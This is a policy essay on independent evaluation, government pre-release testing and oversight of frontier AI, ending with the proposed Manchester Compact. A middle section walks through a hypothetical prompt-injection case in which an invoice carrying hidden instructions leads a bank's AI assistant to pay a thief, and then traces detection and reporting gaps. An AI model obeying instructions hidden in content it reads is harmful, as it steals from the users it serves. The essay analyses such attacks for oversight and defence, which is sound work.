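Brundage and colleagues also admit that voluntary audits can put responsible companies at a disadvantage, since careless rivals avoid the cost. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's current approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. That is a fair question as long as the company under review chooses its evaluators, however good they are.

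### Governments test before release

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that the law should require governments to test the most advanced models before release. Companies would still run their own tests, and qualified outsiders would add theirs, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Microsoft reasons that the most advanced models may have abilities nobody has seen before, and that governments have useful expertise and sensitive data of their own. It also wants a debate about banning the most dangerous capabilities.

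Microsoft has its own interests here, since it develops models and sells access to other companies' models. It wants governments to build on emerging industry standards, which would save time but also give companies considerable influence over the test.

People disagree about which government should be in charge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a leading AI developer's plan to make CAISI the American government's main evaluator. Under the plan, federal law would adopt much of what the states have passed and then override the state laws. State legislators may not welcome this. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot".

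History gives some support to compulsory testing. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine only after one product killed more than 100 people in 1937. It would be better to require testing of AI systems before a similar disaster happens.

But public testers can be secretive or follow political orders. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the secrecy of the American testing framework. In June 2026 the White House got Anthropic to withdraw a model but published no test results to justify it. A legal duty to test would be much safer if the same law made the government publish its criteria and let companies appeal.

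### Outsiders get their own right of access

Raji and colleagues argue that audits tend to serve the companies and their customers, while other people bear much of the harm. A company that makes software for the police, for example, will listen to the police before it listens to people in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

Official testers can have the same blind spot. NIST regularly tested face recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups, so it missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST began measuring these differences in 2019, after an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, had audited such software for them.

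*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes a similar case about the EU. It objects that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to the data they would need to check a system, and calls for such a right. The Digital Services Act provides such access, but Raji and colleagues criticize it for including only academic researchers.

The main objection to giving outside researchers access for security reviews is that a hostile government could set up a research group and apply. This is a good reason to exclude model weights from any general right of access, but a weaker reason to withhold incident records with the dangerous details removed, or to ban people who test a product through its ordinary interface.

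Raji and colleagues' best examples also concern bias, which outsiders can spot more easily than the cause of a hijacked payment.

### What the disagreement is about

Part of the dispute is the factual question of whether governments can keep up with AI companies. Trump doubts it, as do Brundage and colleagues, while Microsoft thinks they can if they build on the industry's work. AISI and CAISI have found serious flaws that owners missed, so a government can assemble a good team. But both test by invitation, and neither has had to test every leading model by a legal deadline and then defend its conclusions in court. The EU's AI Office will have to do something like this, with about 40 people in its safety unit.

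An auditor could also learn a good deal about companies' honesty by comparing a year of internal incident records at several companies with what each one disclosed. Anthropic reported break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed, whereas OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored their own staff. Outsiders don't know which is more typical, because they hear only about the cases that become public.

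Even with better evidence, a bank and its customers could disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that hostile messages would hijack the bank's assistant once in every million conversations, at an average cost of $2,000. At a million conversations a day, the cost would be about $730,000 a year. The bank might easily accept this if the assistant saved it $20 million in wages, but a customer whose rent money disappeared might not, even if the bank refunded it a month later.

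Self-policing leaves this choice to the company, within whatever limits customers and courts impose. UK prime minister Andy Burnham thinks AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Raji and colleagues would add the people who bear the risk without having bought the product. Hugging Face is an example, because it never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

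### Following one flaw through the bank's assistant

Suppose a customer forwards an invoice that contains hidden instructions, and the bank's AI assistant pays $4,000 to a thief. The customer could notice that the money is gone, though perhaps not for weeks. The bank's fraud software might flag the unfamiliar payee sooner. The request looks like any other to the cloud company. The AI company may not see the conversation, and if it does, it can't easily tell a fraudulent payment from a real one.

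The bank can find out what happened from its records, which show what the assistant read and which tool it used. It should then replay the invoice many times, because an attack that works only occasionally would probably fail in a single replay. Only the AI company can investigate why the model followed the instructions in the invoice, and it needs the whole conversation and the exact model version to do so. The cloud company may have the only reliable record of that version.

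The bank can also act fastest. That afternoon, it could start requiring customers to approve every new payee, even without understanding the model. The AI company might add a filter within days and retrain the model over several weeks, but a filter that catches this invoice could easily miss a reworded one. The cloud company can suspend the service, but that would stop everything the assistant does, including the payments.

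It is much less clear who must be told. One $4,000 theft would probably be too small to report under the EU's and California's rules for AI companies, or under the EU law that makes banks report major IT incidents to their supervisors. A British bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report attacks within 24 hours, but only serious ones. The duty in ETSI's standard to warn customers about unresolved threats fits the case better, but the standard is voluntary.

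If the bank did nothing, its national supervisor could order it to restrict the assistant. If the AI company did nothing, the European Commission could order it to fix the model, provided the company sells the model in the EU and the Commission finds a breach of the AI Act. No single authority is responsible for the whole assistant. AISI, a hired auditor or an outside researcher could only give advice. For a large bank, the quickest way to put pressure on the AI company may be to threaten to change supplier.

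The report also has to pass between organisations, and it can get lost each time.

| From | To | How the report gets lost | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Bank | Staff file it as ordinary fraud | Attach the assistant's log to every disputed payment |
| Bank | AI company | Privacy rules hold up the conversation, or the attack fails when someone replays it | Agree in the contract what to send, and replay it many times |
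| AI company | Its other customers | The flaw gets no CVE number, because it concerns the model's behaviour | A contractual duty to warn customers |
| AI company | Rival owners | They have no routine way to share reports | A coordination body |
| Any of them | Authorities | Each incident is too small to report | Count similar incidents together |

The last of these gaps could be the most expensive. A thief who took $4,000 from each of 500 customers, spread evenly across 50 banks, would make $2 million, but each bank would see only ten small frauds. If all 50 banks used the same model, the model's owner would be well placed to recognise the pattern, but only if the banks had reported the cases.

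### Do more reviewers mean more security?

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI systems with more reviewers are more secure, but there is a simple argument that they should be. If each of four independent reviewers has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76).

Independence matters a great deal here, because reviewers with the same kind of access can miss the same flaws. Suppose all four have only black-box access, and 60% of flaws are impossible to find that way. Each reviewer finds 75% of the rest, which is still 30% of all flaws. Together, the four now find just under 40%, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same access could not raise the total above 40%. One person with access to the training records might add more than all of them.

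Some repeated checking is useful. For example, METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake in its account of its own training. But thousands of business customers waste effort if they all ask the same supplier the same questions. Brundage and colleagues argue that customers could rely on a shared audit instead. They roughly estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million, or $100 each if 10,000 customers split it. Any mistake by the auditor would affect all of them, so it might be sensible to pay a second auditor too.

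Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner Irregular caught the mistake that gave Claude models internet access, and EY skipped parts of its Facebook audit because the Commission was already investigating them. Brundage and colleagues partly attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to a similar problem, excessive deference to the manufacturer's own checks.

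Responsibility can also become unclear after harm has occurred. Londono asked whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable if the government had approved its model. If not, a government test could leave victims worse off than no test. A law on testing should therefore state that passing does not protect a company from lawsuits.

Each extra reviewer also adds to the risk of a leak. If each had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one among ten reviewers would be almost 10%. The real figure is unknown, but Hugging Face, a possible evaluator for Anthropic, had a break-in in July.

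Small firms have a different problem, because much of an audit's cost is fixed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.12% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 10% to 20% for one that brings in $3 million. Desai, whose own firm sells such assessments, warns that prices small developers cannot afford would leave gaps in the market. A small business that builds on an audited model could reasonably run just a few tests of its own and tightly limit what its assistant may do. A small company that trained a dangerous model would be harder to excuse from an audit, because its size does not protect the people it might harm.

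### The Manchester Compact

Governments could avoid repeating each other's work by agreeing on common tests. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
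- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Under the plan, AISI would do much of the technical work. It is due to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. A country without its own testers could rely on AISI's results instead of spending years building its own institute, and companies would face fewer versions of the same test.

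Burnham's announcement left difficult questions open, including who counts as an independent expert and what happens to a company that refuses to let one in. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Until there is an agreement or a law, AISI will still need the companies' permission for access. It lost some of its access for several weeks that autumn after the White House intervened, and a country that depended on AISI's results would have lost them at the same time.

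Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Without the United States, the Compact could do little about most of the leading companies. China's absence would matter less for testing models, because the best Chinese models have public weights, and AISI and CAISI have already tested one without anyone's permission. But public weights reveal little about how a company guards its unreleased models or handles an incident, and foreign inspectors could check these practices only if China let them in.
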